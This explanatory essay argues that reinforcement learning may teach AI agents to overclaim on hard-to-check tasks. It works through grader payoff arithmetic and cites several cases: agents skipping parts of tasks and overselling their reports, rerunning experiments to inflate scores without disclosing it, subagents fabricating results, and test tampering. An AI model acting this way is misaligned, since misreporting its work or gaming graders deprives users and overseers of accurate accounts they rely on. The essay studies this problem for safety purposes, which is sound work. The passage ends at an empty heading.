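# Why AI agents may gain more from overclaiming as their tasks become harder to check

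## Agent tasks, graders and overclaims

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and then reports what it did. Developers train these agents in large part by scoring their attempts at tasks. When checking the work is slow or expensive, the grader may rely on the agent's own report, and some researchers argue that this teaches agents to claim to have done more than they did.

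Suppose a software company asks an agent to review 50 files of code for security flaws. The agent opens 30 of them, finds four real flaws and writes a summary claiming that it reviewed all 50. A manager who reads only the summary cannot tell that the agent skipped 20 files, or whether those files contain another flaw. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a test suite of tasks much like this one.

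### The work, the outcome and the report

The work is what the agent did, such as opening files, running searches and issuing commands. Agent software usually keeps a step-by-step log of the work, which engineers call a transcript. The outcome is the state of things when the agent stops. The report is the agent's own account, usually its final message or write-up. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates outcome from report with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

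A booking leaves a record outside anything the agent writes, whereas the product of a code review is itself text written by the agent. The list of flaws is in the same document as the claim about the 50 files, so a reader who doubts either one has to check the code or the log.

A grader is the person, program or AI model that scores the agent's work. A language model used as a grader is usually called an LLM judge, and it often scores each criterion in a written list called a rubric. A verifier is whatever the grader uses to check the work itself and not only the agent's report, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a second model that inspects the files. Some graders have no verifier and must rely almost entirely on the report.

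### How a score becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model's higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build the labs' training tasks. They describe a cycle in which the model attempts a task, a grader (typically automated) scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

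Some widely used training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries the file review four times and the grader gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.65. The first two attempts scored 0.25 above average, so training shifts the weights to make what the agent did in those attempts more likely, and what it did in the other two less likely. If all four attempts had scored the same, the agent would have learned nothing from them.

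An LLM judge may write a page of comments on an attempt, but standard RL discards the comments and keeps only the score, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out. If an attempt that read 50 files and one that read 30 both score 0.9, training treats them as equally good. Smyth and colleagues note that RL for agents often assigns a single reward at the end, so a high score reinforces every step, including steps that nobody examined. If an agent reads 30 files carefully and makes one false statement about the other 20, the reward reinforces the reading and the false statement equally. They add that this does not in itself favour overclaiming. It could do so if reports that look successful earn reward when the work is incomplete.

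### What makes a task hard to check

A task is checkable if a grader can reliably tell, within its budget of time, money and expertise, whether the agent succeeded, and hard to check otherwise. The same task can therefore be checkable for a regulator who will spend a month on it but hard to check in a training run.

Training budgets are tight because training needs so many attempts. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that a model can practise a task only if it can start over, make many attempts and be rewarded automatically for each one. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) divides a verifier's reliability into faithfulness, which is how much of the user's intent the check captures, and robustness, which is whether its judgements hold up when a model trains against them. The paper argues that most existing checks meet two of three requirements: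 faithfulness, robustness and low cost. Software tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wanted. LLM judges are cheap and faithful, but an improving model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but there are never enough experts.

Some tasks have no test. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives an example from financial services, where an agent rewords a user's query before searching a document collection. The quality of the new wording depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own vocabulary. Only a specialist can judge it, and the judgment is a matter of degree. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended work in general in similar terms: many different answers can be valid, each may satisfy only part of the request,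 and no single fixed criterion captures success.

Other tasks have a good test that takes too much expert time to run often enough. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With help from the papers' original authors, they wrote rubrics containing 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. That is about 416 criteria per paper, or up to 100 hours of checking, and they found that grading one attempt could in practice take an expert tens of hours. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted RL tasks on which at least one attempt in 64 or 128 succeeds, which suggests that labs run roughly that many attempts per task. At 20 hours each, grading 64 attempts at a single task would take one expert 1,280 hours, or eight months of working time.

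Starace and colleagues turned to an LLM judge, which cost about $66 per attempt. Even at that price, grading 64 attempts would cost about $4,200, while the company Mechanize estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per task. A newer judge might well cost less, but accuracy was also a problem. Their best judge scored 0.83 against experts' verdicts on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

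Other tasks are hard to check because experts disagree about them or because the results arrive too late to help. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected professional assignments from 44 occupations, which take an experienced worker seven hours on average. Experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which casts some doubt on the Qwen Team's confidence in expert review. A company that adopts a new strategy may need two years to find out whether it was a good one, and even then luck and competitors make it hard to tell. A training run cannot wait that long, so the grader relies on what an expert, or a model imitating one, thinks of the strategy today.

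How much experts disagree depends heavily on the question. *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, used the pairwise agreement measure from GDPval and found that human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. Its rubrics cover computed values, required fields and explicit formatting rules. This figure isn't directly comparable with GDPval's, because GDPval's experts had to judge which of two whole pieces of work was better. The comparison still suggests that a developer can get near-perfect agreement by asking narrower questions, but whatever those questions leave out goes unchecked.

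The 50-file review is only partly easy to check. A short program can determine whether the agent opened every file by comparing the log with the list of files. Checking whether the agent caught every flaw is much harder and might take a second full review. A grader that never looks at the log leaves both unchecked.

### Length and difficulty

The length and difficulty of a task do not determine how hard it is to check. A program can easily check a mathematical proof of many thousands of lines if the proof is written in a formal language that computers can process, while people may dispute a one-page strategy memo for years.

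In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Others take about as much effort to check as to do, and Wei's announcement of the essay gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Yet a computer can do either instantly, so the sum is perfectly checkable. In GDPval, a comparison takes an hour and the work itself takes seven, but the verdict is still unreliable. A grader has to check work reliably within its budget, and the ratio of checking effort to working effort is only a loose guide to whether it can.

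| | Checkable | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short and easy | Correcting a typo that makes a software test fail | Rewording a search query for a bank's document archive |
| Short and difficult | A hard Sudoku | A one-page strategy memo |
| Long and easy | Copying 5,000 invoices into a ledger whose correct entries are on file | Summarising the main complaints in 500 customer interviews |
| Long and difficult | A formal proof of a deep theorem | Investigating a company before buying it |

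### Overclaims and their neighbours

An agent overclaims when it reports more work or success than its own record supports. This standard comes from Smyth and colleagues, who compare the agent's final response with the evidence in its context. Their test doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. An agent that read 30 files but claimed to have reviewed 50 has overclaimed, even if those 30 contained every flaw in the code.

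If an agent reads all 50 files but takes a dangerous function for a harmless one and reports no problem there, it has made an honest mistake rather than an overclaim, because its report still describes its work accurately. An omission is subtler. If the summary lists four flaws but leaves out how many files the agent read, a reader will naturally assume it read them all. Smyth and colleagues count omissions separately from explicit overclaims but classify both as "misleading". That seems fair to the reader, although an omission gives a grader no false sentence to catch.

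False success is a claim of completion that the final state of the environment contradicts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. A false success is often also an overclaim, but not always. An agent might request a refund and receive a confirmation, after which the payment system drops the request. If the agent then reports the refund as complete, its report is a false success but not an overclaim, because the agent's own record supported it. Advani also distinguishes false success from what Cao and colleagues call "corrupt success", where the end state is correct but the agent broke the rules to reach it, for instance by skipping a required policy check.

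Calling an overclaim a lie requires further evidence that the model believed the claim was false and meant to deceive. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, vaguely specified tasks, they often stopped early and oversold what they had done, but he had not seen them lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. When he asked whether a model had completed the full instructions, it would typically admit at once that it had not. To Greenblatt, this suggests both that the model does not lie when asked and that it may have known at some level that the job was unfinished.

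Reward hacking means scoring well by unintended means. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes it as finding unintended solutions that bring a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a simulated claw, supposed to grab a ball, learned to hover in front of it so that a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball. An overclaim is reward hacking when it raises the score. If the grader catches the overclaim and marks the attempt down, the hack has failed. An agent can also hack its reward without saying anything false in its report, for example by rewriting the tests meant to judge its code.

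The argument about incentives does not depend on intent. The claw had no concept of an observer. Rogero explains that simple learning systems find high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforces it because it scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a language model can also take actions that consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader in some way and let their beliefs about it guide their actions. An agent could overclaim out of habit or because it has worked out what the grader likes, and during training the two might produce the same reports. They would produce different reports if the agent came to believe that the grader wanted something else. Greenblatt suspects a mix of habits and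 motivated reasoning more than any settled plan, and he puts most of the blame on how graders score hard-to-check tasks during RL.

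## The argument and the payoff of a false claim

The argument that training teaches agents to overclaim has four premises.

1. Developers are giving agents more and more work that graders cannot reliably check.
2. When graders cannot check the work, their scores depend more on the agent's report.
3. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to do whatever the grader scored highly.
4. Graders rarely catch false claims about such work, and rarely punish the ones they catch.

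If all four hold, overclaiming pays better as work becomes harder to check, and agents should do more of it.

Most of this argument is empirical and could be false. Labs might keep agents mostly on work with good tests. A grader who cannot check a report might distrust it instead of relying on it. Graders might also punish the few false claims they find so heavily that overclaiming lowers an agent's reward on average. The premise about reinforcement learning is more certain because it nearly describes what the algorithm does, but whether an agent picks up a particular habit in a particular training run is still an empirical question.

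A moderator of the forum LessWrong gave a shorter version of the argument in a notice recommending Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks, the grader cannot distinguish looking successful from being successful, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful usually takes less effort, so training ends up favouring it. The moderator traced this idea to an older essay by Paul Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*.

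### Greenblatt's observations and hypothesis

Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, gave the clearest recent statement of the argument in that essay, published on 15 April 2026. He noticed that agents tended to leave out the harder parts of a task, especially parts that a program could not easily check. He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations, and told it to be thorough because it was working alone. On projects like this, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its final report. The reports tended to list at length what the agent had done, sometimes with checkmarks, but he almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done part of the job badly.

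In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The task had a verifier in the existing tests, but these all passed because they still tested the old code, so they could not distinguish a finished conversion from one that had barely started. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

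Greenblatt mainly blames the way graders score hard-to-check tasks. More specifically, he guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and not saying so. He acknowledges that much of this is guesswork, because he inferred the cause from the behaviour of finished models and in many of his examples could not tell a bad incentive from a lack of ability. He also allows that some of the behaviour may come from training that generalised badly, and he does not know how much would remain if every current training task had perfect incentives. His use of agents is also unusual, since he often leaves them to run for a long time on very difficult projects, where he expects these problems to be more common.

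One piece of second-hand evidence fits his hypothesis. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He suspects the two differences are connected, because Anthropic may have trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such tasks but also teach them to game the grader. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and the two companies' training differs in many other ways.

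Sam Marks, who works at an AI lab and broadly praised the essay, replied to Redwood Research with a description that allows for a different cause. In Marks's account, current models follow rules of thumb that work well where success is easy to verify, and try only superficially elsewhere. An agent trained mostly on checkable tasks might declare every task complete because its training tasks usually were complete by the time it stopped. This could happen even if no grader ever rewarded a false claim. Greenblatt's observations alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but developers could do so by training the same model with and without hard-to-check tasks and comparing its reports.

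### What a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and knows it. If it admits this, the grader pays it h, some partial credit for its honesty and for whatever it did finish. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it earns 1. With probability q the grader discovers that the claim is false, and the agent then loses L. The false claim therefore earns (1 − q) − qL on average, and it pays better than admitting failure when

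(1 − q) − qL > h, or equivalently q < (1 − h)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is a threshold. If the grader's chance of catching the false claim is below it, the agent does better by overclaiming. For h = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 if the grader gives a false claim zero with no further penalty (L = 0), so the grader has to catch more than four false claims in five to make honesty the better policy. If the penalty is as large as the reward for success (L = 1), the threshold drops to 0.4.

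The detection probabilities below are illustrative, but they give a sense of how far apart two tasks can be.

| Average payoff after a failure | Coding task with good tests (q = 0.95) | Week-long research report (q = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it (h = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Claim success, no penalty (L = 0) | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Claim success, penalty equal to the reward (L = 1) | −0.90 | 0.70 |

On the coding task, the agent does better by admitting failure, even without a penalty for false claims. On the research report, a false claim earns more than three times as much as an admission, even with a penalty. To make admitting failure the better choice there, the grader would need to set the penalty at more than 4.3 times the reward, or give more than 0.85 for an admission, nearly as much as for success. Spot checks could help by raising q.

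Only errors caught before the grader gives its score count towards q, so a value of 0.15 may be reasonable for research even though other researchers often find mistakes eventually. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) accepts that in most fields later experiments or real-world use expose errors that the first check missed. It argues that research on keeping AI systems safe lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. It adds that AI-written research may rely on arguments that people cannot follow at all. For an agent in training, late detection is a problem in any field, because the agent has already had its reward if someone refutes the report a year later.

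The same arithmetic applies to exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that when an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model never scores better by answering "I don't know" than by guessing. The paper proposes telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. This is the payoff inequality with h = 0, L = t/(1 − t), and 1 − q corresponding to the chance of being right.

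But that substitution matters, because a guess on an exam earns credit when it is right, while an agent's false claim earns credit when the grader misses the error. The exam penalty works because the examiner has an answer key. Without one, a grader's chance of catching a false claim, q, may be close to zero, and then even a very large penalty hardly changes the average payoff.

### When the agent is unsure and the grader is sceptical

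The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows it has failed, but often it will not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a similar scoring rule for factual questions gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely that is.

Suppose instead that the agent has a chance s of having succeeded, and that graders always accept true claims. A confident claim of success now gets caught only if the work failed and the grader notices. The probability of this is (1 − s)q, which replaces q in the inequality. If the agent in the coding task is only 50% likely to have succeeded, its chance of getting caught falls from 0.95 to 0.475. With no penalty, a confident claim earns 0.525 on average, compared with 0.2 for admitting doubt. With a penalty of 1, it earns only 0.05. So even with an excellent test suite,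 an unsure agent has a reason to sound certain unless the grader penalizes wrong claims instead of only withholding the reward. This could help explain why Greenblatt so rarely saw agents express doubt about their own work.

The calculation also assumes that the grader gives full marks to any claim it has not refuted. A sceptical grader might give less, since many such claims are false. For the research report with no penalty, it would have to cut the reward for an unrefuted claim from 1 to below about 0.24 before a failed agent would score higher by admitting failure. But a grader that cannot tell true claims from false ones would have to make the same cut for agents that had succeeded. A good research report would then receive only slightly more than an admission of failure.

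### How harder tasks raise the gain

An agent can hide a failure only when it fails, which happens with probability f. Its average gain per attempt from claiming success after every failure is therefore f × [(1 − q) − qL − h]. Harder tasks can raise this gain if the agent fails more often (higher f), false claims are detected less often (lower q) or honest partial work earns less credit (lower h). The table shows each change separately, with L = 0 throughout.

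| | f | q | h | Gain per failure | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| More failures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Poorer detection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Less credit for honesty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| All three changes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Any one of these changes alone raises the gain from this starting point, so the argument can hold even if the other two do not occur. Together, the three changes multiply the gain by twelve.

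More frequent failures, however, add to the gain from overclaiming only where a false claim already has a higher payoff than admitting failure. On the coding task with q = 0.95 and no penalty, an agent loses 0.15 each time it claims success instead of admitting failure. If the task gets harder but the tests stay as good, the agent fails more often but would still lose by lying about each failure. This is why a hard Sudoku gives an agent no reason to overclaim. Poorer detection, by contrast, can raise the payoff of a false claim above that of admitting failure, even if the agent fails no more often. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that become harder to check, whether or not they also become harder to do.

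The case that harder tasks lower h is weaker, because many graders of checkable work already give no credit for admitting a gap. Some can give partial credit, such as 0.7 when seven of ten software tests pass, whereas an admitted gap in a strategy memo may just make the whole memo look worse. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which runs software tests on an agent's code. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge whose rubric may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts. If training graders resemble these benchmarks, h is already close to zero on many checkable tasks and has little room to fall.

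Still, h does seem to affect what models learn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during RL. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. A program could check the answers to the questions used, so the result may not carry over to a week-long research task.

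### Why do the work at all?

When false claims are harder to detect, an agent also gains less by succeeding than by falsely claiming success. Real success earns 1 and a false claim earns 1 − q(1 + L), a difference of q(1 + L). With no penalty, that difference is 0.95 on the coding task and 0.15 on the research report.

Suppose an agent could finish the skipped part of a task with probability 0.6 if it tried, and would claim success either way. On the research report, trying adds only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 to its average score. If training subtracts 0.1 for the extra length, the agent scores higher by skipping the work and claiming to have done it. On the coding task, trying adds 0.57, so the agent still scores higher by trying, even with the same length penalty.

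This calculation connects two of Greenblatt's complaints, that agents stop early and that they oversell. He suggests agents may have learned to stop early because training rewarded shorter attempts, or because an agent that ran out of room in its context window (the text a model can take in at once) would fail the task. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached that limit. The reward for completing the job would normally counteract either pressure, but that reward may be small when the work is hard to check.

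### From payoff to behaviour

A higher payoff does not guarantee that an agent will learn to overclaim. RL can reinforce a false claim only if the agent makes one during training. If every attempt at a task ends with an honest report, comparing the attempts does not show how well a dishonest report would have scored.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models on coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, but one never came across the loophole in one group of tasks and so never learned to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difference between model families. When nobody asked for exploits, GPT-OSS models used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen models in under 5%. The researchers suspect that the difference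 is related to how slowly Qwen learned to hack in RL.

This obstacle is probably low for overclaiming. Some of the exploits in Yudelson and Ivanov's study took ingenuity, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, whereas a false claim like "I reviewed all 50 files" takes only one sentence. Even if an agent made a false claim in only one attempt in 1,000, a batch of 64 attempts would have about a 6% chance of containing one. Over 10,000 tasks, about 600 batches would contain a false claim that the grader could reward.

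*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that training pushes a model towards the more highly rewarded of two answers only while the model still gives both. This makes the habit of overclaiming harder to undo, because a developer who raises h after admissions of failure have almost disappeared may find few left to reward.

The habit also has to persist outside training. Yudelson and Ivanov found that their models cheated more than before on unfamiliar tasks, but much more on software tasks than on others, and often gave up after trying one exploit. The researchers think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to score well. This counts against assuming that rewarding overclaiming in training will automatically produce it everywhere. Overclaiming may carry over to new tasks more easily than a software trick, since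 nearly every agent task ends with a report, but their experiment did not test that.

Developers also train models to be honest, which works against overclaiming. Greenblatt writes that character training and similar techniques had not overcome the problem in practice. His judgement is about the models he used, and a company could presumably put more weight on honesty than Anthropic had by early 2026.

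### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents. He put the chance that it would be virtually eliminated at about 45%. Both forecasts cover the whole pattern he described, on tasks as demanding for future agents as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

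He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, meaning those where experts often disagree, programs are no help, and checking an answer may not be much easier than producing one.

Overclaiming can decline even if training rewards it, because labs have commercial reasons to fix what their customers notice. They can do so by grading those tasks better, which raises q. The LessWrong moderator suggested that this pressure would be weakest where customers could not identify the problem well enough to complain. The moderator still expected some pressure there, since people would notice if one model's software turned out better, even if they could not explain why.

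Eight months into the forecast year, the evidence is mixed. One reader commented on the Redwood Research essay that Opus 4.7, released a few days after it, was better at finishing whole tasks. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of a later model, also found honesty considerably improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those tests looked for conduct such as tampering with the scorer, which differs from writing a misleading report. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. However, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found in September that when agents left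 file reviews incomplete, 80.4% of their final reports were misleading.

Greenblatt's prediction about very hard-to-check work will be more difficult to settle. Researchers can use an agent's log to check whether the agent read the files it claims to have read. But if the agent claims that an argument is sound, and experts cannot agree on whether it is, researchers cannot tell from the log whether the agent overclaimed.

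## Is the gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks growing?

The argument's first premise is that developers are giving agents more and more work that graders cannot reliably check. Discussions of it often confuse two gaps. The performance gap is that agents may do better on checkable tasks than on hard-to-check ones. The verification gap is that agents may be able to do work that people cannot practically check.

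The argument depends on the verification gap, because agents gain from overclaiming on tasks where graders rarely catch false claims, even if agents fail no more often on those tasks than on others. A performance gap alone is not enough. If agents coded well but told jokes that nobody laughed at, the performance gap would be large. But an agent would gain nothing by claiming that its jokes were funny, because people could already tell that they weren't.

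A performance gap still matters where a verification gap already exists, because agents that fail more often have more failures to hide.

### A model of the verification gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the verification gap by giving every task two costs. The cost to automate is what a firm would pay to have an agent do the task. The cost to verify is what it would pay for a person to find out whether the agent did it properly. In the simplest version of the model,

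cost to automate = i/K, and cost to verify = w × t/S.

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to agents, so automation gets cheaper as K grows. For the cost of verification, w is the wage and t is the time before the outcome becomes clear, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Delay raises this cost because the checker is responsible for an error until someone finds it. S is the checker's accumulated experience, which lets an expert judge a result without waiting to see how it turns out.

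Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that are cheap enough to verify. In their model, a firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify it if verifying it costs less than a fixed budget.

In an example with hypothetical figures, the wage is $100, the verification budget is $50 per task and the experience level is 10. Verification then costs $10 for each day until the outcome is clear.

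| Task | Cost to automate | Days until the outcome is clear | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that makes a software test fail | $10 | 0.1 | $1 |
| Copy invoices into a ledger | $30 | 0.5 | $5 |
| Review code for security flaws | $60 | 20 | $200 |
| Write a strategy memo | $150 | 500 | $5,000 |
| Repair a leaking pipe | $500 | 1 | $10 |

Agents cost less than the $100 wage on the bug fix, the invoices and the security review, or 60% of the tasks. People can afford to verify the bug fix, the invoices and the pipe repair, also 60%. The two shares are equal, so the measurability gap is zero. But a firm would give the security review to an agent, even though it couldn't afford to check the work. The gap doesn't reflect this because the pipe repair, which people can afford to check but agents can't do cheaply, offsets the security review.

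Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the measurability gap can be negative, and that the danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". The argument about overclaiming depends on the size of this zone. The next table shows how its size changes as agents and checking improve.

| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Measurability gap | Runaway Risk Zone |
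|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20% |
| K doubles | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 40% |
| K rises eightfold | 100% | 60% | 40 points | 40% |
| K rises eightfold and security flaws come to light in 4 days | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 20% |

When K doubles, the strategy memo becomes cheap enough to automate, but nobody can afford to check it. When K rises eightfold, agents also take over the pipe repair. This widens the measurability gap by another 20 points but adds no unverified work, since anyone can see whether a pipe still leaks. A growing measurability gap is therefore only a rough sign that agents are doing more work that people cannot check. Detecting security flaws faster shrinks both the gap and the risk zone, even though agents can still do every task.

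### Human time as the limit

Catalini and colleagues predict that the measurability gap will widen, because they assume that verification is limited by human time. Computing power can keep growing, but people gain experience only through practice. They expect experience to decline, since agents are taking over the junior work through which future experts would have learned to check things.

Part of this assumption is true by definition. In the model, a check that a program can perform, such as a unit test, counts as execution, and only checks that require a person count as verification. This definition makes it hard to deny that human time limits verification, but it leaves open how much work will still need a human check in five years.

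Catalini and colleagues also consider firms that use AI to check AI. The cost to verify then falls as computing power grows, as the cost to automate does, and the measurability gap can appear to close. They argue that this would give firms false confidence, because an AI checker that learned from the same data as the agent would tend to miss the same errors. Their model includes a penalty for these shared errors, which they assume is large but do not estimate. If the penalty is small, AI checkers might keep up with agents, as proof-checking programs have in formal mathematics, and the prediction would fail.

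Another weakness of the formula is that it has no separate term for the labour of checking, which can be large even when there is no long wait for the outcome. In PaperBench, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate a paper, even though the results were already available.

The paper is theoretical and does not measure either share for any real economy. It also describes firms that use agents, not the labs that train them. Labs must score many attempts at each task, so they can spend far less on each check.

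### Evidence of a performance gap in research

Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents do AI research when nobody tells them which method to use.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time.

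OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for running time and excluding the parts outside the task. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

Both agents also overstated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that both knew this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups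 were not directly untrue, so these were mostly misleading omissions, but a person still had to check everything.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye take this to suggest that agents have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

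This is weaker evidence about checkability than it may seem, because the agents did badly even though Epoch's task had a numerical score they could measure as they worked. Inventing something new can be hard for an agent even when a program can check whether the invention works. The overstated write-ups are more relevant, because in them the agents exploited the score's inability to show whether an improvement was real or lucky.

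The research in the other study was harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors then reviewed what the agent had written as if it were a conference submission.

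The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas the authors found reasonable, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

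Rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software produced similar failures. In an earlier project by members of the same team, an agent using the older Opus 4.6 built and released a phone app on its own, which also fits the pattern.

The reviews have some obvious biases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But some of the faults in the agents' papers, such as exceeding the conference's page limit, don't depend on anyone's views about the future of AI.

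### Honest reports on a hard-to-check task

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion look stronger. This fits poorly with the argument about overclaiming. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and withdraw them when the results were poor. Of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, four expected an agent to misreport an experiment and seven expected selective reporting of results.

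The main agents gave work to subagents, copies that each handled part of the project. On five occasions a subagent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been specifically told to double-check, caught all five. Both main agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewing tools and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

Strangely, agents inflated their results on Epoch's task, which had a score, but reported honestly on research that took experts days to judge. The set-ups may explain some of this. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts to AI reviewers, and across about 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An agent that expects a critical reader may see less to gain from overclaiming, even if that reader can't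 check everything. The two studies also used different models and very few tasks, so the contrast could be due to chance. Still, agents do not overclaim on every hard-to-check task.

### A search for the effect of cheap checking

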